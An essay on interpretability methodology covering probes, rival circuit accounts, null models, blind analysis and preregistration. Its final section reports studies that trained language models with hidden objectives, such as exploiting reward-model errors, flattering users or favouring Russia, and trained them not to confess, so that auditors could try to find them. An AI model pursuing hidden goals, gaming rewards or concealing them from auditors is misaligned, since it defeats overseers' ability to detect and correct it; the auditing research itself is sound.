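A prior that helped with Othello can mislead elsewhere, and linear probes may not reveal the mistake. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) studied how language models complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The activations for the seven days lay around a circle, as did those for the months. In many layers, the circle occupied the two directions along which these activations varied most.

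Suppose seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, and a researcher measures their positions along the line from the centre through Monday. Monday is at 1, Sunday and Tuesday are at 0.62, and the other four are below zero. A threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the other days, and similar thresholds along other lines separate each of the others. A researcher who expects one direction per concept would train seven linear probes, see all seven succeed, and report seven separate features. These results would give her no reason to look for the circle, so she could miss that a network can add days by moving around it.

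Finding the circle does not show that a model uses it. GPT-2, an early language model, also has circular representations of days and months, but Engels and colleagues found that its accuracy on both tasks was trivial. So they looked for evidence of use in models that could do the tasks.

The circle may itself need correcting, since *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes it. One of its experiments uses 6,720 prompts that express uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and varies how strongly each prompt favours one of them. Such prompts can help to distinguish a ring from spokes because the midpoint between Monday and Wednesday on a ring is Tuesday, which is the wrong answer for someone undecided between the other two.

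*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features linearly, from a weak version, that they represent some features linearly. Several counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Barez and colleagues treat linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. No failed probe could refute the weak version, but a researcher can learn very little from that version about the feature she is studying. To set her prior, she needs to know how often features of that kind have turned out to be linear.

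### Two algorithms with the same scores

More data cannot separate hypotheses that give the same probability to everything the researcher measures. Researchers faced this problem, at least for a while, in work on networks that learn to combine rearrangements. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group called S₅. Given two rearrangements, a and b, the network has to output ab, the rearrangement that results from doing b and then a. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), one of the latest studies of this task, trains on a random 40% of the 14,400 pairs and tests on the other 8,640. The test contains only new combinations of familiar rearrangements, so the network has to learn how they combine.

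Chughtai and colleagues (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm based on representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying matrices matches combining rearrangements, which means that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In their account, the network multiplies the two matrices and gives each candidate answer c the score

score of c = trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)

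where c⁻¹ undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c = ab, because c⁻¹ then cancels ab completely. As evidence, they reported finding ρ(a) and ρ(b) in the network's embeddings, the first numbers it assigns to its inputs, and ρ(ab) in its MLP activations.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on the same kind of task and described a different algorithm, which sorts rearrangements into classes called cosets. For example, sorting the 120 rearrangements by where they send object 1 gives five cosets of 24. In a simplified version of the algorithm, the network uses the cosets of a and b to determine whether ab sends object i to place j. If it does, the network adds a point to the score of every candidate c that also sends i to j. It repeats this for all i and j.

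The two accounts describe different internal steps, but a short calculation shows why they are hard to tell apart. One four-dimensional representation comes from writing each rearrangement as a 5 × 5 table of zeros and ones and removing the part that is the same for all of them. In this representation, the trace for c is the number of objects that c and ab send to the same place, minus 1. The coset algorithm's points add up to the same number, but without subtracting 1. The right answer scores 4 by the trace and 5 by the coset algorithm, while a candidate that differs from it by a swap of two objects scores 2 and 3. Because the two scores differ by 1 for every candidate, the network's predictions are the same under either account.

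Most of the internal evidence also fits both algorithms. The entries of a's table record where a sends each object, so anyone who looks for ρ(a) in a network that sorts by coset will find it. The network's hidden layer also contains facts about where ab sends each object, so ρ(ab) will turn up there too. These findings are evidence against memorisation, but their likelihood ratio between the two algorithms is close to 1. A researcher who gave the representation account a prior of 80% should still give it about 80% after finding all three terms.

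That prior was reasonable. Chughtai and colleagues point out that their algorithm generalises one that earlier work had found in networks trained to add numbers modulo 113. But 113 is prime, so that group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, and a network has no intermediate cosets to use. Even a strong result for the representation account on modular addition could not show whether it would beat the coset account on S₅.

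The two accounts make different predictions about individual neurons. If a neuron's input from a depends only on where a sends object 1, that input takes at most five values across the 120 rearrangements, whereas an arbitrary mixture of the entries of ρ(a) can take many more. Stander and colleagues based their account on the first kind of structure, which a search for ρ(a) across the whole embedding would miss.

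In 2024 Wilson Wu and three colleagues combined parts of both accounts with structure that neither had described. They also set a stricter test: an explanation had to yield a proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy, using less computation than checking every pair. The earlier explanations alone yielded no useful guarantee. The new one guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for a little under half of the networks they trained on S₅. For the rest, the explanation may be incomplete, or the proof may just be too loose. The dispute has so far ended with a third account, which a researcher who divided all her probability between the original two could not have reached by updating.

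*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) adds a theory of how training produces features built from representations. The theorem is consistent with both the description from Chughtai's team and the coset description, because a feature that sorts rearrangements by coset is also built from representations. It also concerns networks trained on every pair, with none held back to test whether they generalise.

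### A test that every feature passes

In both of these episodes some measurement could have gone against the researcher's belief. A mistaken prior is safest when the method guarantees the expected answer. In 2022 Collin Burns and three colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, a way to look for a language model's knowledge without telling the probe which answers are correct. They turn each question into two statements, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no, and train a probe p on the activations for both. The probe tries to minimise

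[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The squared difference penalises inconsistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The other term penalises a probe that gives both statements 50%. The idea is that truth has this consistent structure, so a probe that fits it has probably found what the model treats as true.

Other properties have the same structure. Suppose some of the questions mention an animal. A probe could give p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 whenever a question mentions one, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. This probe is perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss is zero, even though it ignores the correct answers. The same is true of any other rule that assigns yes or no to each question. Ten questions allow 1,024 different assignments, and only two of them match the correct answers or their exact opposite.

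A linear probe is less flexible than this, but usually not by enough to help. With 1,000 questions and 4,096 activations per statement, it can generally get close to zero loss for almost any division of the questions. Testing it on new questions rules out random divisions, but not divisions based on properties the network encodes, such as topic or tone.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that arbitrary features satisfy the consistency condition, and showed that the problem arises in practice. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt at random, the search could find a probe that told the words apart instead of one that tracked the correct answer. In another experiment, the prompt included a fictional character's opinion, and the probe could pick up that opinion. They concluded that such methods seem to find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations.

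A low loss therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and so do a hundred low losses taken together. A researcher who calls each one a discovery of knowledge may still feel that the evidence is accumulating.

Burns and his colleagues did have better evidence. They checked their probes against the known answers on ten datasets, and the probes were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. The probes could have failed this test, so their success supports the claim that something close to truth stood out in those datasets. But the method was meant for questions whose answers people don't know, where nobody can run this test and a different feature may be the most prominent.

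### Neurons that respond to one class

By contrast, researchers did correct a popular belief about single neurons. Some neurons in a network that sorts images respond strongly to one class, such as cats, and weakly to the rest. A common index of this class selectivity is

(highest class average − average of the other classes) ÷ (their sum)

so a neuron that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. Such neurons are easy to describe, and many researchers treated them as building blocks of what the network does. Morcos and Leavitt review how this belief fared, including in their own experiments.

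Researchers first tested whether selective neurons matter more by ablating neurons in trained networks, with mixed results. Morcos and others found in 2018 that highly selective neurons were no more important than neurons with no clear preference, and perhaps less. Another team confirmed this for single neurons but found that selectivity was mildly helpful when many neurons were removed together. In language models, one study found that removing neurons selective for linguistic features hurt performance more than removing less selective ones. In another, removing a famous "sentiment neuron" barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment.

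Someone who believes a neuron matters can attribute it to redundant pathways when ablating the neuron does no harm. If ablation does hurt performance, that may only show that the rest of the network developed with that neuron in place. Morcos and Leavitt add that ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons.

In 2020 they therefore added a penalty for class selectivity to the training loss, so that the network had to learn the task with neurons that were less selective. If selectivity were necessary, accuracy should have fallen. They found that networks largely didn't need it, and that reducing it sometimes improved performance. In a follow-up, networks with less selectivity also coped better with naturally occurring corruption in their inputs.

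Suppose a researcher is 90% confident that networks need selective neurons. A harmless ablation might have probability 0.4 if she is right, because other neurons may duplicate the ablated one, and 0.7 if she is wrong. Seeing one lowers her confidence to 84%. Training a network without selectivity and without loss of accuracy might have probability 0.05 if she is right and 0.8 if she is wrong, so this result lowers her confidence from 84% to 24%. Enough harmless ablations could have lowered it as far if the results were independent. But the same duplicates would probably have compensated for the loss of one neuron after another, so ten harmless ablations in one network would have been much weaker evidence than ten independent results.

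The experiment refutes only the inference from "this network has many selective neurons" to "networks work by means of selective neurons". Selective neurons could still matter in an ordinary network, because a network that can do without them may use them when training allows it to.

Researchers have tested few other beliefs in the field this way. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most circuit analysis examines a single model, often at a single point in training, and call for experiments that intervene while a network is learning. Retraining a large language model to test one belief about its neurons takes far more compute than training a small image classifier many times, so beliefs about the largest models are likely to rest on ablation and patching for longer.

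## Null models and rival hypotheses

A low loss in contrast-consistent search proves little because the search would have produced one even if the hypothesis were false. A researcher can often discover such a problem before she looks at her real result by running the same method on a null model, a system in which the claimed mechanism cannot be present. She can then estimate how probable the result is if her hypothesis is false. This is one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio, and it does not depend on her prior.

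Suppose a researcher counts a probe accuracy above 80% as a success and expects 95% of networks that have learned the property to succeed. If 60 of 100 networks with random weights also succeed, a success favours "learned" over "random" by a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If only 2 of the 100 succeed, the ratio is about 48. A sceptical colleague may dispute the 95% estimate, but he can measure the success rate of random networks himself.

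### Saliency maps from untrained networks

An early example is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. For the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a gradient-based map consists of the two weights, so changing the weights changes the map. In a second test, they compared the original network's maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels.

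Morcos and Leavitt report that many methods produced nearly identical maps in both tests. The maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither the network nor its training data. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient method, among those that failed.

The test images can also contribute to a failure. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from a random network's. If an image contains only one object, a good map and an edge detector may well highlight the same pixels. A null model therefore helps only if a working method would give a different result on it.

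### Random labels for probes

A probe is trained on labels, so a high score may reflect its own capacity to learn them. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. To measure the probe's capacity, the researchers randomise the labels and leave the network unchanged.

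For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag and relabels the whole corpus accordingly. "Walk" might become a preposition wherever it occurs. Grammar is no help in predicting these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97% on the real tags and 92% on the random ones has a selectivity of 5 points, and may get most of its score from memorising words. One that scores 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points and is better evidence, despite its lower accuracy. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers at similar accuracy. Barez and colleagues interpret low selectivity as leaving open whether the probe relied on the property or on something else, and it doesn't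 show that the network lacks the property.

Control tasks give each word a fixed random label, so activations that identify the word contain everything a probe needs to predict the label. This violates the assumption behind these tasks, which is that activations contain no information about the labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting scored 74% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests had indicated the opposite. A high control score may therefore reflect the network's memory for words as well as the probe's.

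Researchers can also design the labels to rule out a particular rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. One control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any other connection between the activations and the labels. All 50 probes at the layers the paper concentrates on beat this control, so position alone can't explain their performance. The average margin was 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

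### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that predicted the emotions shown, because the researchers had made so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons solves that problem, but it doesn't rule out an effect that is far too large to be chance and that a random network would also show.

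Méloux and colleagues therefore propose the following test:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy on new examples or how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score.
3. Create B null models, for example by giving the same architecture new random weights B times.
4. Repeat the whole method on each null model, including training a new probe or searching for a new circuit.
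5. Count the null models that score at least as high as the trained network, and calculate

p = (1 + number of null models scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

If the trained network were no different from the random ones, its rank among the B + 1 networks would be random, so p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Adding 1 counts the trained network itself and keeps p above zero.

They first tried this on BERT, with 100 random networks and probes for whether a film review was positive or negative. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish BERT from the random networks at any layer. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can probably learn that "awful" marks a bad review. BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, so the result is not good evidence that BERT learned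 nothing about sentiment.

For parts of speech, only the middle layers remained significantly better than the random networks. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information. Much of that information is already in the embeddings and survives passing through random layers. The comparison measures how much training added to what the random networks already carry.

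A third experiment varied the null model, keeping Pythia-160m's trained embeddings but using random weights in every later layer. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates from the embeddings alone and about 38% after the random layers. Pythia's own layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was about 25 standard deviations. So the later layers almost certainly add some geographical information, but someone who compared the final score only with guessing would credit them with information that was already in the embeddings.

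The number of null models limits what the test can detect. Méloux and colleagues point out that 20 are enough to reach significance, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21, or about 0.048. But the trained network must beat all 20 for a significant result. If it is truly better than 97% of random networks, it has only a 54% chance of doing so, which makes a negative result weak evidence. With 100 null models, the result is still significant if up to four match or beat the trained network, and its chance of passing rises to about 82%. Random weights need no training, so the extra networks take fairly little compute, and some other null models, such as a random rotation of the activations, take even less.

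### Features and circuits

Sparse autoencoders need null models too, because people judge them partly by how easy their features are to label. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each sampled feature, then tried to use that label to distinguish passages with the activating tokens correctly marked from passages with other tokens marked. As a further control, the team fed trained models fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

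In the largest model, the labels worked about equally well for trained and random networks, while those from the noise control were close to useless. A high labelling score for a large model therefore rules out pure noise, but its likelihood ratio between a trained network and a random one is near 1. In the smallest models, the random networks did worse than the trained ones, and earlier work on one-layer transformers also found a clear difference.

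Trained and random networks did differ in how many distinct tokens activated each feature. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas features from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. A wide range alone doesn't distinguish trained networks, since the noise control had one too. But of the systems tested, only the trained networks combined good labels with features that broadened with depth. Heap and colleagues also note that a random network performs a simple computation, which preserves or amplifies structure in the text, and the autoencoder may be describing that computation correctly.

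For circuits, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit should be as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse.
- **Independence.** After the researcher removes the circuit, the remaining network's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
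- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researcher has added to the circuit.

Two hand-built circuits passed all three tests. Four circuits discovered in trained transformers did worse. The one that continues repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and the one that completes software documentation passed only minimality. The circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence and the circuit that chooses a later year failed every test. Yet the discovered circuits differed greatly from random subnetworks, so the same circuit can look good or bad depending on what it is compared with.

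In the equivalence and independence tests, a circuit passes unless the data show that it falls short of the ideal, so a small dataset makes passing easy. Suppose a circuit outperforms the full model on 40% of inputs instead of 50%, and the test allows no tolerance. It would pass about 87% of the time with 20 inputs, but less than 1% of the time with 500. A reader therefore needs to know how many inputs were used before treating a pass as evidence.

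Comparing a task's circuit with another task's circuit is a stricter test than comparing it with a random one, and the component-level circuits that Li and Subramani extracted did poorly on this test. This supports the rival hypothesis that such circuits consist largely of general-purpose components that the model needs for every task. That hypothesis would also explain why the circuits were so consistent across a task's examples. With one circuit-finding method, a median of 89% of the components in an example's circuit recurred in at least half of the task's examples.

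In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the beginning-of-text token. Not every comparison supported the rival hypothesis. With neuron-level circuits, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 points more than ablating other tasks' circuits under one circuit-finding method, and by 26.8 points more under the other. Ablating only the components that the addition circuit did not share with another task's circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy at addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

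### Designing a test between two rivals

A result that is stronger in a trained network than in a random one rules out only the hypothesis that any network with that architecture would produce it. Most serious rival hypotheses concern what the trained network has learned, and this comparison leaves their relative odds almost unchanged. To distinguish between them, the researcher needs an experiment for which they predict different results.

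Given "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", a language model should continue with a number above 73. A researcher patches one attention head with its activation from the same sentence with 1901 as the starting year, and the model's preference for years after 73 falls. She thinks the head rules out years up to the starting year. A colleague thinks it raises the probability of the ten years after the starting year, because most wars are short. Both accounts predict the fall, so a larger effect or a hundred more prompts would hardly help decide between them.

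Next, they write down what each account implies for other patches. They choose a sentence that begins in 1943 and patch in the head's activation from 1973. On her account, the head now rules out years up to 73. On his, it favours 74 to 83 instead of 44 to 53. They compare the odds the model gives to pairs of years, since these aren't affected by probability moving to or from other years:

| Account | Odds of 76 against 98 after the patch | Odds of 60 against 98 after the patch |
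|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Unchanged | Fall |
| Next ten years | Rise | Unchanged |
| The patch failed | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The second pair of years matters because a broken script would also produce "unchanged". Before running the experiment, they agree on how probable each pattern is under each account, allowing for side effects of the patch. If the pattern in the first row has probability 0.7 under her account and 0.05 under his, seeing it should make both of them multiply their odds on her account by 14, whatever their priors. If the odds of 76 against 98 fall sharply, which neither account predicts, they should look for a third account.

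Writing out the predictions can also keep the researchers from running a useless experiment. Suppose the colleague had instead proposed that the head excludes earlier years and gives each later year a weight 5% smaller than the year before. Moving the starting year from 43 to 73 would multiply the weights of 76 and 98 by the same factor, so their odds would stay the same. This account predicts the same changes as a lower bound combined with a fixed preference for earlier years elsewhere in the model. Comparing pairs of years could not distinguish the two accounts, so the researchers would have to measure something other than the model's output.

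An experiment can show that two rival hypotheses are both incomplete. Méloux and colleagues describe a tiny network with an input of 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does one containing only B. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't help a researcher choose between them, because they are the same size and their nodes play identical roles. But if she sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the B-only circuit doesn't predict. Setting B to 1 refutes the A-only circuit in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts both results. In a large network, a researcher may not know which interventions would expose a duplicate route.

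Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists used a similar strategy on mice preparing a movement. Activity on both sides of a motor area predicted the movement. Each side might have maintained its own activity, the two might have held redundant copies, or each might have depended on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. The results supported a combination of these hypotheses, in which either side can maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

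### Who chooses the rivals

A critic may object that this only moves the bias to an earlier stage, because the researcher's prior determines which rivals she finds plausible enough to test. She may also choose a weak rival without meaning to. If her result has probability 0.9 under her own account, 0.01 for a random network and 0.7 under a serious alternative, she can report a likelihood ratio of 90 or about 1.3, depending on which rival she compares against. Méloux and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't stop anyone from choosing a task that makes a favoured explanation rank highest.

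The objection is correct that the prior affects which rivals the researcher tests, but it does less damage there than when she interprets a result. The paper shows which rivals she tested, and a colleague can add another without accepting her opinion of it. Her ratio of 90 against the random network would still be correct, but it wouldn't help answer his question. She would find it much harder to correct for an unrecorded tendency to interpret unclear results in her own favour.

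She can reduce the problem further by asking someone who doubts her account to name the rival and state what it predicts. In the example of the years, the colleague had a reason to make his account as strong as possible, and she had a reason to look for a patch on which it would fail. Both may still have missed the true explanation, and a team may not want to spend this much time on every feature or head. The method makes most sense for claims that other work will depend on, for which comparison with a random network is usually too weak a test.

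## Blind analysis, advance predictions and tests with known answers

Even after two researchers agree on a test, either can unknowingly steer the analysis towards the answer she expects. An analyst who sees a disappointing score may look for bugs, drop odd prompts or try another layer until the score looks right. Physicists try to prevent this with blind analysis, in which nobody sees the result until the team has settled on its method.

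### Hiding the result

Edge's *Blind Analysis* describes two common techniques. When physicists measure a single number, a computer can add a secret random offset to it, which they remove only after finishing the analysis. When they are looking for a signal, they can hide the part of the data where it would appear, develop the analysis on the remaining data and on simulated signals, and only then look at the hidden part. Symmetry's *the facts and nothing but the facts* reports that physicists looking for the Higgs boson used this second technique on new data after seeing hints of the particle in data collected up to the end of 2011.

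MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a physicist, urged scientists in more fields to adopt blind analysis. It requires researchers to debug their programs before they know the result, so they can't look harder for bugs when the result is unwelcome.

The evidence that physics needed blinding is indirect. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, write only of "at least circumstantial evidence" that experimenters' expectations affected past measurements. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* shows measurements of the relative lifetimes of particles called B mesons. Their chi-squared, a measure of scatter around the average, should have been about 13 but was 4.5. If the measurements were independent and their stated uncertainties correct, they would agree this closely only about 1.5% of the time. Some teams may have stopped looking for mistakes once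 their results matched earlier values, but they may also have overstated their uncertainties.

Blinding also has drawbacks. A team that thinks of a better method after seeing the result must either publish the worse analysis or admit that it already knew the result when it chose the better one.

In interpretability, an analyst could label features without knowing which network they came from. A colleague trains sparse autoencoders on a language model and on a copy with random weights. He takes 100 features from each, shuffles them, and gives her the passages that activate each one. She decides which features represent a meaningful concept, and he reveals their sources only after she has handed in her answers. Suppose 30 features from the trained network and 10 from the random one are clearly meaningful, and another 40 from each are unclear:

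| How she treats unclear features | Trained features counted as meaningful | Random features counted as meaningful | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the source, counts only the trained ones | 70 | 10 | 7 |
| Blind, counts all | 70 | 50 | 1.4 |
| Blind, counts half | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Blind, counts none | 30 | 10 | 3 |

Blinding makes her treat both networks alike, though it doesn't settle how she should treat unclear features. In this example, equal treatment alone cuts the ratio by more than half.

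The blinding can fail if something other than meaning reveals a feature's source. For example, features from random networks tend to respond to only one or a few different tokens, so the colleague should choose features that respond to similar numbers of different tokens. He can also test the blinding by asking her to guess the source of each of the 80 unclear features. Someone with no clues would get 50 or more right less than 2% of the time.

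A secret offset wouldn't work for an analyst comparing probes across layers, because she could still see which layer scored highest. She could instead develop her code on another property, such as grammatical number, and run it only once on the property she cares about. In a circuit study, she could decide which prompts to exclude before learning whether each run ablated her circuit or another task's. All these designs need a second person or a program to keep the secret, as Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* notes about blinding in psychology.

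In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues hid information from 950 online participants who judged explanations of image classifiers, such as heatmaps of the regions that supported a prediction. When participants saw one prediction about a bird photo with a heatmap from the GradCAM method, they accepted 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. Their acceptance was therefore very weak evidence that a prediction was correct, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.08. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, though some participants may simply have tended to say yes.

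To limit the bias, the team showed four predictions with their explanations side by side, hid the names of the species, and asked which prediction was correct. Participants had to compare the explanations and couldn't rely on what they knew about birds. With GradCAM heatmaps, they chose correctly 71% of the time when the classifier had been right, but only 26% of the time when it had been wrong. Guessing would have given 25%, so the heatmaps did almost nothing to help them correct the classifier's mistakes. A similar test for feature labels would give someone a label and four sets of passages, and ask which set the label describes.

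### Committing to a plan

Preregistration instead requires the analyst to deposit a dated plan before collecting data. The plan sets out her hypothesis, what results would count against it, and how she will analyze the data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results.

In 2021, Anne Scheel and two colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. They found that 96% of the ordinary papers reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports. Many of the registered reports were replications, but only about half of the original studies among them found support.

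The comparison wasn't a randomised experiment, and researchers may choose the registered format for hypotheses they doubt. But if both groups tested equally plausible hypotheses and differed only in what got published, journals would have had to publish positive results at about 30 times the rate of negative ones to turn 44% into 96%. Flexible analysis probably accounts for part of the difference too, since it can turn negative results into positive ones.

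Machine-learning researchers have tried preregistration at workshops, including one at NeurIPS 2020 where reviewers judged proposals before the authors ran their experiments. The workshops were too small to show whether preregistration changes how often researchers report success.

Researchers can explore freely on one part of the data and preregister a test on the rest. This leaves room for exploratory work, which many interpretability researchers would say they can't plan. For example, no plan would have mentioned the alternating neurons that helped Nanda find the linear code in Othello-GPT. The researcher who tried 20 probes on a network without the information had a 64% chance of finding at least one that passed by luck. If she had picked one of those and tested it once on fresh data, it would have had a 5% chance of passing again, which would have cut her overall chance of a false finding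 to about 3%.

This calculation assumes that a probe that passed by luck has no advantage on the fresh data. It often has one, because both halves of the data share the same flaw. With Garg's number comparisons, for example, a probe could pass on both halves by tracking the wording. The confirmatory data should therefore use different templates or topics, and preferably include a second network.

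### Predicting and fitting

Researchers often treat a successful prediction as stronger evidence than an explanation that fits results they already had. Philosophers have debated this since the nineteenth century, when William Whewell defended the special value of prediction and John Stuart Mill denied it. Mill's side argues that the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on when someone learned the result.

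Timing can still matter, because it affects which hypotheses people propose. Suppose 30% of a researcher's explanations of attention heads are right. She writes one down and then runs five interventions. If the explanation is right, it has a 0.9 probability of predicting all five outcomes. If it is wrong, it has an even chance on each, so the probability is 1/32. When all five predictions succeed, the probability that the explanation is right rises from 30% to about 92%. If she instead runs the interventions first and revises her explanation until it fits, a wrong explanation would also end up fitting. The fit then has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the probability stays at about 30%.

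On this view, which Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober developed in 2004, prediction matters because it makes overfitting less likely. The view also explains why some evidence that was known before a theory can still strongly support it. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. In 1915 Einstein derived the extra shift from general relativity, which had no adjustable number he could have set to match it. Few explanations of a neural network are as hard to adjust, so a prediction dated before the result is usually the easiest way to show that nobody adjusted the explanation to fit.

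Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether looking inside a network helps predict how it will handle new kinds of input. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A network could succeed by checking either that a string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses or that they were properly nested. The two rules agreed on all the training strings but disagreed on strings such as ")(", which the team kept out of training.

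The team used only the familiar strings to look for attention heads that tracked where the nesting went wrong. A network with such a head usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. In tests on networks held out from the analysis, the team measured how often a predictor ranked a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen other one, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Information used to predict the rule | Held-out networks, familiar training settings | Held-out networks, new combination of depth and weight decay |
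|---|---|---|
| Presence of a nesting-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the settings were familiar, someone who knew only a network's depth, width and weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training) predicted its behaviour better than someone who looked inside. Looking inside gave better predictions only when the combination of settings was new. So even when an interpretation makes successful predictions, they still need to be compared with predictions made without it. The team may also have settled on its definition of a nesting-tracking head after seeing how some of these networks behaved, so the test on held-out networks is somewhat weaker evidence than a prediction registered in advance.

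Accurately predicting behaviour from the heads also didn't show that the heads implemented the rule. One type of head was common in nesting networks, but when the team flattened the networks' attention, networks with this type followed the nesting rule more often. These heads seem to be a by-product that interferes with the rule, although a researcher could still have used them to forecast behaviour.

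### Opponents who agree on a test

A person who writes down a prediction may choose an easy one. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree choose the predictions together, so each side has a reason to make the other's predictions risky.

Neuroscientists tested two theories of consciousness using predictions that supporters of both had agreed on beforehand. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image. Global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the image appeared and another when it vanished. The Cogitate Consortium, a group committed to neither theory, ran the experiments with 256 participants. It reported in 2025 that it did not find the sustained synchronisation and found little sign of the burst when the image vanished. Each theory's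 supporters continued to defend it.

They could do so partly because a failed prediction doesn't lower confidence in a theory by a definite amount unless someone has stated how probable the predicted effect was. Suppose a supporter gives her theory 80%, and everyone agrees that the predicted effect has probability 0.3 if the theory is false. If she said beforehand that the effect had probability 0.9 under her theory, its absence lowers her confidence to 36%. If she decides afterwards that the probability was only 0.5, her confidence falls only to 74%.

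The same procedure would suit disputes about circuits. In the disagreement over how networks combine permutations, supporters of the coset account could have predicted that there would be neurons whose input takes at most five values. Supporters of the representation account could have said how often they expected to see such neurons, and both sides could have asked a third group to look for them.

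### Planted answers

Researchers can't check their interpretation of an ordinary network against a known correct answer, so they get around this by training networks to have a property they chose in advance. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective: exploiting errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then asked four teams, none of which knew the objective, to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The successful teams could search the training data as well as study activations, so the outcome doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

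A team can't play again once it knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per investigation.

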